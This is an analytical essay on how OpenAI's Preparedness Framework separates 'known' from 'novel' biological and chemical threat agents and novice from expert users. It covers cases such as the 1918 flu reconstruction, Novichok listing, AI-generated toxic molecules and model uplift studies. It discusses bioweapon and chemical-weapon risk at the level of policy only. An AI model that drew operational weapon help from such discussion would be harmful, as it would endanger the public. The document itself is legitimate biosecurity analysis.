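The departures are more informative, because a company that changes a familiar scheme has usually found that part of it does not work for its purposes. All the changes concern the expert and novel side, which combines a more capable attacker, a new agent and a larger harm. Google DeepMind removed novelty and kept a test of harm. Meta gave harm its own scale. Anthropic first defined this side by the attacker, then mainly by the harm, and now by the expertise that the attacker lacks. The developers broadly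 agree that AI should not help a novice make a known weapon, but not on which of the three factors makes the danger on the expert and novel side worse.

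## What makes a biological or chemical agent "known" or "novel"?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines neither "known" nor "novel". It also varies its wording, and each variation would put the boundary in a different place.

The High threshold refers to "known" threats, but OpenAI uses the phrase "known reference-class threats" to describe the resulting harm. In statistics, a reference class is a group of cases similar enough to compare, so the longer phrase seems to include any threat of a familiar kind. A new strain of an old pathogen, for example, might belong to a known class even though the strain is unknown.

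A "novel threat vector" at the Critical threshold is supposed to have "no ready precedent". A precedent is a past event, so an agent that scientists have studied for decades might qualify if nobody had ever used it as a weapon. The automation half of the threshold uses the phrase "regulated or novel", which combines a legal category with a scientific one. Read literally, it excludes agents that scientists know well but no law controls.

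Later documents add to the confusion. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI gives the "discovery" of novel agents as an example of top-tier ability. People usually discover things that already exist, so the word fits an obscure natural virus at least as well as an engineered one. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), a plan for using AI against outbreaks, defines "biological threats" as covering natural outbreaks, accidental releases and deliberate misuse, but does not separate known from novel. The thresholds can't be using this definition, because a novice does not "create" a natural outbreak.

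### How OpenAI restates its own thresholds

In its July 2025 system card, or safety report, for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice "create severe biological harm", which it called its defined threshold for High. This wording adds severity to the framework's threshold and omits "known", so a model that helped a novice cause severe harm with an entirely new agent would meet the restated threshold.

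The added severity changes little, since the framework already sets a general minimum of severe harm. Dropping "known" matters more, but OpenAI probably did not intend it as an amendment. Later in the same card, OpenAI gives the "threshold of record" as helping novices acquire or create, and deploy, "known biological threats". The looser version has persisted, however. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* treated that model as High on a similar basis in August 2025. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' published documents, shows the restated threshold still on OpenAI's GPT-5 page after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

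The ChatGPT agent card is unclear about whether a modified version of a known agent still counts as known. One of OpenAI's two main scenarios involves people who "modify" known threats, and the attack sequence that the company studied in most detail could include modifying a known respiratory virus. This usage treats an altered virus as a known one. But when the card reports a separate test of help with novel weapons, it groups published work on "modifying" threats with work on creating novel ones. OpenAI doesn't say how much modification makes a known agent novel.

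OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shortens the scheme to a "novice pursuing a known pathogen" and an "expert pursuing a novel pathogen". A pathogen causes disease by infecting its host, so these phrases leave out chemicals, toxins and new ways of using old agents, all of which "threat vector" might include. The phrases appear under a heading that covers chemical threats, so they are best read as shorthand.

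In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios for *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that AI had not yet led to the creation of "completely unknown" biological threats that had never existed before. He said the company was more worried about people replicating "things that experts already are very familiar with".

Familiarity to experts is a workable test, and it fits the idea that a High model spreads existing expertise to more people. It is also broad, because microbiologists are familiar with many organisms that no government has listed and no army has used. But Heidecke was describing the two ends of a range, agents that are very familiar to experts and agents that are completely unknown. An agent that appears in one forgotten paper falls between them, and the interview remark isn't enough to classify it.

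### Six ways for an agent to be new

Much of the difficulty goes away once "new" has an object. An agent can be new to any of six things:

- It is new to nature if it has never existed outside a laboratory or a computer.
- It is new to the published record if no paper, patent or public database describes it.
- It is new to the history of weapons if no state or group is known to have developed or used it as one.
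- It is new to legal lists if no government or treaty names it.
- It is new to existing defenses if current vaccines, drugs, treatments or detectors do not work well against it.
- It is new in its making if somebody produces a familiar agent by an unfamiliar route.

Novelty to nature gets the most attention of the six and is probably the least useful. Being artificial does not make an agent more harmful to its victims. The test also fails for chemistry, since mustard gas does not occur in nature but armies have had it for more than a century.

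The published record matters most for judging what an AI model contributes. A model can help a user by finding a published description, explaining it and correcting the user's mistakes, but if no description exists, it has to help invent something, which requires a different ability and is usually harder. Heidecke's remark and Sandbrink's distinction between chatbots and design tools both fit this sense of "known" best.

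Existing defenses matter most in judging how much harm an agent could do. OpenAI's concern about the lack of safeguards against Critical threats applies to an old agent that no drug can treat, but not to a new one that an ordinary vaccine would stop.

OpenAI therefore uses "novel" both to describe how hard the model's task is and as a proxy for how unprepared the world would be. The two often go together, because nobody stockpiles vaccines against an agent that no one has thought of. When they don't, the framework gives no way to choose between them.

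The other senses have narrower uses. If a weapon has never been used in an attack, analysts have no past attacks from which to estimate its danger. Legal lists determine what inspectors and suppliers look for. A new way of making an agent may weaken controls that depend on guarding existing samples, even if the agent is centuries old.

### Where official lists draw the line

OpenAI's thresholds mention only one official list, the CDC's, whose top group is properly called Category A. The CDC's page *Bioterrorism Agents/Diseases* gives four criteria for the group: easy spread, high mortality, the potential for public panic, and the need for special public health preparations. The NC Communicable Disease Manual's *Bioterrorism Agents/Diseases* (2007) reproduces the full list: anthrax, botulism, plague, smallpox, tularemia, and viral hemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola.

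The CDC's first criterion is wider than OpenAI's "ease of transmission", because it covers agents that are "easily disseminated or transmitted from person to person". Anthrax meets it by dissemination alone, and the CDC's *Bioterrorism Overview* uses anthrax as its example of an agent that does not spread between people. Tularemia and botulism, which is caused by a toxin, do not spread between people either. Unless OpenAI's "transmission" includes deliberate release, half of the six entries therefore lack the property it uses to describe the class. A new agent exactly as dangerous as anthrax would then not meet OpenAI's standard, even though anthrax helped to define it.

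A "novel" Category A agent is also an odd idea, because the CDC has already named the agents in that category. *Communicating in the First Hours*, the CDC's guide to public statements in an emergency, lists pathogens that someone might engineer for mass spread in the future under Category C, the third priority. The ranking reflects what health agencies most needed to prepare for when the CDC drew it up, around 2000. OpenAI avoids a contradiction by writing "comparable to", which makes Category A a measure of an agent's severity only, not a test of whether it is new.

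The US select agent rules legally require laboratories that hold any of several dozen listed organisms and toxins to register with the government, and their staff to pass security checks. The rules list agents by name, but regulators have had to extend them to keep up with biology. They also cover genetically modified versions of listed agents and genetic material that could give rise to certain listed viruses, and they exempt some weakened strains. A modified version of a listed agent is therefore usually still a known agent in legal terms.

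The select agent list also includes some novel agents made in laboratories. In 2021, the CDC added certain hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19, but not the COVID-19 virus itself. An agent can therefore be both regulated and novel, and a virus that isn't novel, such as the one that causes COVID-19, can be left off the list even though it has killed millions of people. If "regulated" in OpenAI's automation condition means being on the select agent list, a model that could make the COVID-19 virus with no human help would not clearly meet the condition. OpenAI surely does not intend that result, and other biosafety rules might count as regulation, but the framework doesn't specify which rules it means.

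The main list for chemicals is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Its three schedules group toxic chemicals and their precursors by the risk they pose and how widely they are used for legitimate purposes. Schedule 1 chemicals have the fewest peaceful uses and the strictest controls. Governments use the schedules to decide what to declare, and inspectors use them to decide what to check, but the schedules were never meant to define a chemical weapon.

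The definition comes from the general purpose criterion, under which any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Chlorine shows why the treaty needs this criterion as well as its schedules. No schedule lists chlorine because industry uses so much of it, but armies used it as a weapon in the First World War and attackers used it again in Syria. The criterion prohibits such use even though chlorine is unlisted.

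The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has a similar criterion but no list of agents. It applies to agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", so it still covers an agent that is artificial or made in a new way. Both treaties cover novel agents, and applying them doesn't require deciding which agents are novel.

### Public cases under the six senses

Two well-documented episodes show how much the senses of "known" and "novel" can differ. In 2005, a team led by the CDC reported that it had reconstructed the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic, which by a common estimate killed about 50 million people. In 2018, Noyce, Lederman and Evans described a synthesized horsepox virus in the journal *PLOS ONE*. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that is not known to cause serious disease in people and may be extinct in the wild. The work was controversial mostly because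 of what it implied for smallpox.

The Novichok nerve agents came out of a secret Soviet program that began in the 1970s. Attackers used one against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from the same poison. In November 2019, the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020.

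Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, described using a pharmaceutical company's design software to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones. Within six hours, the software generated about 40,000 candidates. These included VX, a nerve agent on Schedule 1, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic. The researchers made none of them and did not publish their structures.

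| Case | New to nature? | New to the published record? | New to weapons history? | New to legal lists? | New to existing defenses? | New in its making? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 influenza virus, reconstructed in 2005 | No | No | Yes | Yes, until the CDC listed it that month | Partly | Yes |
| Horsepox virus, synthesized and described in 2018 | No | No | Yes | Yes | No, smallpox vaccines should protect | Yes |
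| Novichok agents after the Salisbury attack but before listing | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Novichok agents after listing | Yes | Partly | No | No, for those covered | Partly | No |
| Molecules generated by Urbina and colleagues' software | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Unknown | Nobody made them |

Several of these entries are judgment calls. The "published record" entry is one, because a former Soviet chemist had described Novichok agents publicly well before 2018, but the open literature was thin and the accounts didn't all agree. Standard nerve agent treatment also helped the Skripals survive, though it did not save Sturgess.

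The 1918 virus is the hardest case to classify under OpenAI's wording. It counts as known by Heidecke's test, since experts had studied the pandemic for decades and published the virus's genetic sequence. But no one had made it into a weapon, so it arguably had "no ready precedent" as a means of attack. Its severity is not in doubt, so if a model had helped an expert reconstruct it in 2004, OpenAI could have defended either answer on whether the threat was novel, and therefore on whether the model was at Critical.

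Novichok agents give a good reason not to read "known" as "on an official list". Under that reading, they went from novel to known between 2018 and 2020 because of a diplomatic decision alone, with no change in their chemistry or in how hard they are to treat. A model that helped experts make them could then have dropped out of Critical under OpenAI's scheme on the day the listing took effect.

The listing did not settle which agents count as known either. In October 2020, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the treaty, reported that the substance used to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny shared structural features with the newly listed Novichok agents but was not itself on the schedules. The term "reference-class" would fit this case better than "known" does, because the substance was new by name but belonged to a familiar family.

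Urbina and colleagues' molecules also raise the question of whether a design counts as an agent at all. A predicted poison may be impossible to make, unstable or harmless. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to helping an expert "develop" a threat, which presumably means more than listing candidates. The published record is an unstable standard for whether an agent is known. If the researchers had posted the 40,000 structures online, they would all have counted as known, and the world would have been less safe.

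### Where does a new species begin?

Biologists have their own criteria for when an organism is new, and a harmless example from 2025 shows how useful those criteria are for classifying threat agents as known or novel. *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI models trained on DNA to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They started from a well-studied phage that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*, and had kept viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the models' training data. Of about 300 designs they tested in the laboratory, 16 produced working viruses.

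One of the 16 phages matched its closest known natural relative across about 93% of its genome. Phages that are less than 95% identical are commonly classed as different species, so this one would count as a new species that no person or natural process had produced before. It is clearly novel in the first two senses.

But it was still recognizably the same kind of virus and infected the same kind of host. Taxonomists chose the 95% threshold because it sorts phages into convenient groups, and it doesn't measure danger. A change far too small to make a new species can matter much more. The Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, which arose naturally in 2021, had roughly 50 mutations in a genome of about 30,000 letters. It was more than 99% identical to the original virus but still escaped much of the protection people had from vaccines and earlier infections.

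A US criminal law on smallpox covers derivatives that share more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence. A clear cutoff like this helps a court decide what belongs with a known agent, but a safety team can't use it to judge whether the remaining difference makes an agent harmless or much worse. Sequence alone is therefore a poor basis for a threshold meant to track "highly dangerous" novelty.

### Lists or functions?

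OpenAI could define "known" and "novel" by list, so that a known agent is one on the select agent list, the treaty schedules or some other named source. Or it could define them by function, according to what an agent does and whether existing defenses work against it.

A list is useful to a company that has to make decisions before a release because everyone can see what is on it, test designers can write questions about it, and two reviewers should reach the same answer. But it would miss familiar agents that regulators have left off for practical reasons, such as chlorine, and close relatives of listed agents, such as the substance used on Navalny. Lists are also slow to add agents. The Novichok agents existed for decades before any schedule included them, and they were added only after an attack in Europe. Part of the delay is hard to avoid, because governments can't list an agent without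 disclosing enough to identify it.

If everything off the list counted as novel, the opposite error would also occur, with too many agents classed as novel. Horsepox would be included, as would thousands of obscure microbes that are no threat to anyone. The words "highly dangerous" in OpenAI's Critical threshold would exclude most of these, but on the basis of severity, so the novelty requirement would add very little.

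Defining agents by what they do comes closer to what people fear. Such a definition would include an unlisted agent that defeated current treatments and exclude a harmless new phage. A 2025 US executive order already takes this approach. It defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" mainly by the effects on an agent's ability to cause disease or spread, and it includes the re-creation of extinct agents, so the 1918 virus would fall under it whether or not anyone called the virus novel. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI bars approved users from such research, using the order's definition.

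An agent's function is hard to establish without making the agent, which an assessor must not do. In 2010, the US National Research Council report *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* concluded that regulators would not be able to identify select agents by predicting their properties from DNA in the foreseeable future. It suggested classifying sequences by their similarity to listed agents instead. Prediction has improved greatly since then, but it is still unreliable for the harder questions. GPT-6 Astra fell short of OpenAI's provisional marks on all four of the company's current tests of biological prediction. A functional definition would therefore miss agents whose danger nobody had foreseen, and reviewers would disagree about many of the rest.

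The general purpose criterion depends on what somebody intends to do with a chemical. It has worked well in the treaties, where inspectors or courts can look for evidence of intent. But it doesn't make the functional approach work for OpenAI, which has to rate a model's abilities before any attacker has used it, when there is no intent to examine.

OpenAI's filters for ChatGPT agent did not distinguish between known and novel biological agents. They restricted any detailed help that would let someone design, alter, grow or deploy a self-replicating biological agent, a category that OpenAI acknowledged includes work on vaccines and medicines. A filter can be that broad because a mistake means a researcher doesn't get an answer. A mistake at the Critical level could halt the development of a model, so the boundary there has to be narrower and easier to defend.

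The two approaches suit different levels. High concerns more people becoming able to do what experts can already do, so OpenAI could tie "known" to published lists and extend it to close relatives of listed agents and to agents that the open literature describes in detail. Critical concerns harm that society could not contain, so it is more useful there to ask whether existing defenses would work, and novelty is one reason to suspect that they might not. On this reading, the unlisted relative of a Novichok agent is known and a harmless new phage is irrelevant. How the 1918 virus is classified depends on how well today's vaccines and drugs would work against it, which virologists can at least investigate.

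## Which combinations of actor and agent have no level?

Even if everyone agreed on what "known" and "novel" mean, neither of OpenAI's two levels would cover a novice with a novel agent or an expert with a known one. The wording is also unclear about people who are neither novices nor experts, novel agents that are only moderately dangerous, and novel chemicals. Some of the levels it does assign are odd. All known agents count the same, however deadly, and the same regulated agent can be High or Critical depending on who makes it.

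### A novice with a novel agent

One defense of the framework is that the combination of a novice and a novel agent doesn't need its own level. An expert can do anything a novice can, so a model that enables a novice to develop a highly dangerous novel agent must also enable an expert to do so, which OpenAI already counts as Critical.

This argument holds for ability, meaning what a person can achieve while using the model. An expert can achieve at least as much as a novice, because the expert could follow the same advice from the model. But the argument fails for uplift, because an expert may gain nothing from help that greatly increases what a novice can do.

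Suppose an expert has a 60% chance of making a certain new agent, with or without the model, while the model raises a novice's chance from zero to 40%. The expert is still more likely to succeed than the novice, but only the novice gets any uplift from the model.

OpenAI's High threshold is explicitly about uplift, since it requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" and gives a baseline. The Critical threshold requires only that the model can "enable" an expert. "Enable" must also imply some uplift, because otherwise a model could reach Critical without contributing anything, if the expert using it could already make the agent. OpenAI reads the word this way in the GPT-6 Astra system card, where it describes the Critical question as whether a model can "uplift an expert".

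On this reading, the combination without a level is a novice making a novel agent that experts could already make without the model. A model that enables this isn't at Critical because it doesn't uplift experts, and it isn't at High because the agent isn't known. If no expert could make the agent without the model, then a model that enables a novice to make it also gives experts a new ability, so it is at Critical.

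The 1918 influenza virus is novel if an agent counts as novel until somebody uses it as a weapon. Scientists reconstructed the virus in 2005, long before ChatGPT, so a model that let a novice repeat the work would fit no level.

OpenAI surely would not leave such a model unrated, and its documents give grounds for rating it either Critical or High. Critical could apply because OpenAI describes the harm at that level as "proliferating the ability" to create a novel threat, and spreading an ability to more people fits novices better than experts. The case for High is that the restated threshold OpenAI used for ChatGPT agent leaves out the word "known". The choice matters because only a Critical rating would oblige OpenAI to halt development.

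The gap may be small in practice. A model that could guide a novice through an entire project on a novel agent would need so much scientific ability that it could probably also help experts make something they could not have made before.

### An expert with a known agent

The case for adding a level is stronger for trained people using known agents, because they carried out the best-known chemical and biological attacks by non-state actors.

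In March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult's chief chemist had a master's degree in chemistry. The cult's biological program, whose failures Sandbrink discussed, was led by a virologist and is not known to have killed anyone.

In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The US Justice Department closed the case in 2010 after concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008 without standing trial, and a National Research Council committee found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the department was right, the attacker was one of the country's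 most experienced anthrax specialists.

At least one case is closer to OpenAI's novice. In 1984, followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh spread salmonella in an Oregon town, with a nurse in a leading role. They made 751 people ill and killed nobody.

Despite this history, OpenAI may still be right to focus on novices. Experts may dominate the record because novices could not make these weapons, and AI could remove that barrier. OpenAI's framework is also meant to prevent thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and these attacks killed far fewer people. But Aum's biological program shows that trained people can fail too, partly because they lack knowledge that a model might supply. A model that helped such a program succeed would make a large difference without necessarily reaching either level.

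A model that helps experts with known agents would often help novices as well, and would then be at High. But a model might give a virologist the missing piece of a known process in terms that a novice could not follow. That model would not be at High, and it would not be at Critical either, because the agent was known.

The same is true of a model that makes a capable person faster. Suppose a chemist could make a known agent in two years with several helpers, and a model let the chemist do it alone in six months. The chemist could already make the agent, so the model has not strictly "enabled" anything, but the police would have less time to notice and no accomplices to question. OpenAI considers scale and cost when it decides which areas of risk to track, but it doesn't mention either in the biological and chemical thresholds.

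The High threshold seems not to cover experts. The framework clearly distinguishes novices from experts, and the 2023 version put helping experts with known threats at Medium, so including it in High now would raise its level without explanation. A very literal reading could still include experts, because OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and a virologist has that background and more.

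NTI's *Risky Business*, an analysis of ChatGPT agent, reports that OpenAI identified two main routes to biological misuse, which NTI calls "novice uplift" and "expert enhancement". The second includes making it easier for experts to create biological threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts the lowering of barriers for experts in the bottom tier, so the company attaches no Preparedness duty to a danger it recognizes.

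As one possible safeguard, OpenAI may argue that a High model is safe because the people with access are trustworthy, and it suggests identity checks and established customer relationships as evidence. Ivins had a doctorate, a government job and authorized access to anthrax. Checks on credentials would do little to stop an attacker like the one the Justice Department described, and the thresholds also leave out this kind of attacker.

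### People between the tiers and people with no training

Most people with scientific training fall between OpenAI's definitions of novice and expert. A laboratory technician or a doctoral student has more than a basic background, but may lack the training or experience to count as an expert.

For known agents, where doctoral students fit depends on how one reads "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". If the phrase sets a minimum, it includes them, and a model that enabled only them to make a known agent would be at High. If it describes a typical novice, the same model would be below High because people with just a basic background would still fail. "Anyone" could also mean that only one unusually talented novice has to succeed, or that nearly everyone with the required background does.

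The word "relevant" is also unclear. A brewer, a nurse and a chemistry graduate all have technical training that could help with part of a biological project, but OpenAI doesn't say whether any of them qualifies.

OpenAI's tests don't settle the question, because they compare the model with specialists. For a virology test used at the High level, OpenAI set the mark at 31%, roughly the 80th percentile among 36 virology experts. For another test, on correcting laboratory protocols, it used the 80th percentile among 19 scientists with PhDs. These scores show what the model knows, but not who could use that knowledge. A model that outperforms specialists might help a novice, a doctoral student or another specialist. OpenAI may therefore rate a model High on evidence that is equally relevant to people the High threshold doesn't cover.

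People with no scientific training are at the other end of the scale, and public descriptions of OpenAI's concern often seem to include them. Fortune (2025) explained "novice uplift" as help for people with limited scientific knowledge, and NTI refers to "beginners". OpenAI's definition excludes people with no relevant background, but a model that could guide them to a known agent would still be at High. The argument from ability works here because the model would also give real uplift to someone with basic training, who presumably could not have made the agent with the tools of 2021 either.

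The text therefore covers people without training, but its ratings cannot reflect how much more dangerous a model that can help them might be. Going from people who have studied some biology to everyone with an internet connection would hugely increase the number of possible attackers, but since the 2025 revision that increase no longer changes the rating.

### Known agents of very different severity

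Known agents differ enormously in how much harm they could do. The smallpox virus killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century before vaccination eradicated the disease. Chlorine is also a known agent, but it can't spread from person to person.

OpenAI's general minimum for severe harm excludes the weakest threats. The GPT-6 Astra card makes this clearer by describing High as help with "known severe threats". But OpenAI does not distinguish between threats above the minimum, so a model that helped novices make a poison capable of killing 2,000 people would have the same rating as one that helped them make smallpox.

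The CDC already ranks known agents, with smallpox in the top category and salmonella, along with other threats to food safety, in the second. OpenAI refers to the top category only to describe how dangerous a novel agent has to be, but it could also use the ranking to attach heavier duties to the worst known agents. Meta's 2025 framework already separates known weapons of medium impact from more harmful ones.

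The framework does let OpenAI treat severe agents differently when it chooses safeguards. OpenAI says it will identify the plausible ways a harm could occur, match safeguards to each, and set a standard for how well each safeguard must work. It could set a much higher standard for smallpox than for chlorine. But this flexibility applies only within the High level. OpenAI would not have to halt development over a known agent, however deadly, if a person still had to do some of the work.

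### Novel agents that are not highly dangerous

A novel threat must be "highly dangerous" to reach OpenAI's Critical level. OpenAI's example and its description of the harm suggest that this means millions of deaths, but its general minimum for severe harm is thousands of deaths or grave injuries. A novel agent that might kill 20,000 people falls between these thresholds.

If a model enabled an expert to develop that agent, the model might have no level, because the agent would be too weak for Critical, and High covers neither experts nor novel agents. A model that enabled a novice to make a known agent with the same death toll would be at High. The gap therefore includes threats that OpenAI considers severe, as well as minor ones that it left out on purpose.

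"Highly dangerous" is more naturally read as a higher standard than the general minimum, because that minimum already applies to both levels and the phrase would otherwise add nothing. But OpenAI never attaches a number to the phrase, and it introduces the CDC comparison with "e.g.", so one could argue that any novel threat above the minimum qualifies, which would close the gap.

Weaker agents also matter as a warning, which is why the 2023 framework counted them at High. OpenAI still looks for early signs. Its current tests for Critical include predicting how changes to a protein affect the protein's function, which a model would probably need to do long before it could design a dangerous pathogen. A good score would inform OpenAI's judgment, but no level covers a model that has helped an expert make a weak novel agent.

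### Novel chemical agents

The term "threat vector" is broad enough to include a chemical, and the category is called "Biological and Chemical". OpenAI applies its biological test results to the whole category at both levels. These facts suggest that a novel chemical agent could in principle put a model at Critical.

The standard of severity makes this hard to apply. OpenAI's only example is biological, and its standard includes ease of transmission. Chemicals don't reproduce or spread by infection, so the harm they cause depends heavily on how much an attacker has. Iraqi forces killed an estimated 3,200 to 5,000 people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, in one of the deadliest chemical attacks on civilians in history. That is above OpenAI's minimum for severe harm but far below millions of deaths.

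A novel chemical could therefore be very dangerous by ordinary standards and still not be "highly dangerous" in OpenAI's sense. It would not fit High either, because it is not a known threat. The automation half of the Critical threshold would not cover it, because that half is limited to biological threats. On a strict reading, even a model that designed and produced a new nerve agent without human help might have no level.

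OpenAI's reliance on biological tests could hide the problem. The software that Urbina and colleagues used to generate toxic molecules was a chemistry tool that needed no information about viruses. A general-purpose model could likewise be much better at chemistry than at biology, and biological scores would then understate the chemical danger. OpenAI chose biological tests because biological threats are potentially more severe. That is a good reason to test biology first, but it doesn't show that biological ability predicts chemical ability.

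### A regulated agent made with or without people

For a regulated biological agent, the level depends on how much human skill is still needed to make it. A model that helps an expert make the agent reaches no level, one that enables a novice to make it reaches High, and one that makes it without human intervention reaches Critical, even though the agent and the number of deaths could be the same in all three cases.

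This makes sense if the levels are meant to track how many people could carry out an attack. Laboratory skill is one of the main obstacles to making a biological weapon, and full automation would remove it and let one person do the work of many. Full automation is thus a natural end point for OpenAI's 2023 scale of skill, although the current version no longer includes the step before it, which covered people with no training.

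On a strict reading of OpenAI's condition "without human intervention", a model that did everything except one simple step, such as moving a sample between two machines, would stay at High even though the person doing that step needed no skill. OpenAI could avoid this by asking only whether any skilled human work remains.

OpenAI's two documents also describe the automated work differently. The *Preparedness Framework* refers to the full "engineering and/or synthesis cycle", so a model that only makes the agent could qualify. The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the same wording for the threshold but gives the example of a model that handles everything from design and acquisition to production and deployment. If an assessor treated that example as the standard, a model that could make a weapon but not deploy it wouldn't qualify.

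### Thresholds as tripwires

OpenAI could reply that it never meant to classify every possible combination. Two thresholds may be enough if a model with an ability that neither covers would nearly always have crossed one of them already.

There are good reasons to leave some combinations without a level. A model that can help a novice with a novel agent can almost certainly help one with a known agent, so it is already at High. The same is probably true of a general-purpose model that helps experts develop moderately dangerous novel agents. Two thresholds are also easier to test and explain than a level for every combination of skill, novelty and severity. OpenAI (2023) called the framework a "living document" from the start, so the company can add cases as they become realistic.

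OpenAI's staff also don't apply the wording mechanically. The Safety Advisory Group considers all the evidence and can ask for deeper research, including laboratory studies and outside assessments. The company has tended toward caution, acting on its concerns about Astra, as it had with ChatGPT agent, without proof that the model had crossed a threshold. It is therefore unlikely to ignore an obvious danger just because the agent is novel and the user is a novice.

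But the reply works much better for High than for Critical. OpenAI's leading models are already rated High for biology and chemistry, so a later model's rating might not change if it became able to guide people with no training, help an expert make a moderately deadly novel agent, or help a novice make smallpox. Every combination between a novice making the least harmful threat that counts and an expert making a potential pandemic agent now falls under High or under no level.

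A High rating also does not guarantee that the safeguards cover the missing combinations. OpenAI chooses safeguards by working out how the harm associated with a threshold could occur. At High, that harm is terrorism by non-state actors using "known reference-class threats". A safeguards report could therefore meet the written standard without addressing a novice who wants to make a novel threat agent. OpenAI's filters for ChatGPT agent went further and covered all self-replicating biological agents, but the company chose this for one product and could narrow the filters without changing the framework.

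The Safety Advisory Group can use its judgment to fill some of these gaps, but only if something prompts it to look for them. Its review starts from test results, and OpenAI organizes its tests around the two levels. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still has one set of tests for High biological capabilities and another for Critical ones. If a model doesn't reach the thresholds on these tests, the group may recommend no further action. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without the group's participation.

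The tripwire argument is weakest for specialized models, because it assumes that models will help novices before they seriously help experts. That order is plausible for a chatbot that explains things to everyone. But a model built for professional biologists might greatly speed up expert work on known agents while being almost useless to a novice, without crossing either threshold.

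## How much do models help people with known agents?

Researchers can't use a real weapon to test whether a model puts known threats within a novice's reach, so they have asked people to answer questions about dangerous work or to do similar laboratory work with harmless materials. In the best recent studies of each kind, models helped novices a great deal with the questions and much less, if at all, in the laboratory.

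### Experts and students in 2024

*Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (Patwardhan, Liu and colleagues, January 2024) reports OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, then its leading model. Half of the 100 participants were experts with doctorates and professional laboratory experience. The other half were students who had taken at least one university biology course, much like the people with basic training in OpenAI's 2023 framework. The researchers randomly assigned participants in each half to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, then graded their answers to questions about the stages of creating a biological threat.

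On a ten-point scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts without it, while the gap for students was 0.25 points. For completeness, the gaps were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Experts seemed to gain more, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

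That September, OpenAI assessed o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It found the model significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning how to reproduce a known threat. It gave o1-preview a CBRN rating of Medium, up from GPT-4o's Low a month earlier. OpenAI said o1-preview could not give novices meaningful help because they would still need "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

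Luca Righetti, a biosecurity researcher, argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that OpenAI's tests did not establish that o1-preview was unable to coach a novice. OpenAI was preparing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released the model before it had results to share, relying instead on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti reasoned that such tests could rule out this ability only if they were easier than coaching a novice and the model plainly failed them.

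| Test | What it asks | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | What is wrong with, or missing from, a common laboratory protocol | 81% | About 79%, with Google |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Details of threat creation that people outside the field rarely know | 69% | OpenAI gave no figure |
| Cloning Scenarios | What a multi-step DNA experiment would produce | 39% | 60%, with specialist software |

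Only the third test showed a clear gap, and Righetti doubted that it mattered much. The test's designers wanted to know whether models could help professional biologists with new research, and making some CBRN threats involves no DNA cloning. The model also had to answer each question in one attempt without the software that experts used, whereas a novice could work through a problem with the model step by step. The software might not have helped, though, because such tools had no clear effect on o1-preview's cloning score when the US AI Safety Institute provided them.

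OpenAI later supplied the missing figure in its system card for ChatGPT agent, which put the 80th percentile of PhD experts at 63% on the tacit knowledge test and the experts' consensus score at 80%. If the questions had not changed, o1-preview had already beaten most individual experts on the test that came closest to the work of making a known biological threat. Righetti concluded only that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview belonged at High, and he wasn't sure that OpenAI could either.

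He also pointed to an earlier result that makes it risky to judge a model by how it scores alone. On a set of long-form biology questions, OpenAI had found that novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, while experts with the internet scored 30–50%. A month later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o by itself scored about zero on what appears to be the same test. Unless OpenAI changed the questions or the grading in between, novices using GPT-4o did far better than GPT-4o alone.

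### A High rating without proof

In July 2025, OpenAI justified its precautionary High rating for ChatGPT agent by saying that its previous models were already "on the cusp" and that a series of small improvements could take a model over the threshold. This is a sensible way to treat gradual change, but it means that no particular result showed that a novice could now make a known threat.

ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA but scored below the median expert's 42%. It beat the average expert on 350 virology questions. Every other model tested did too, including GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low a year before, so beating experts on this test can't show when a model becomes High.

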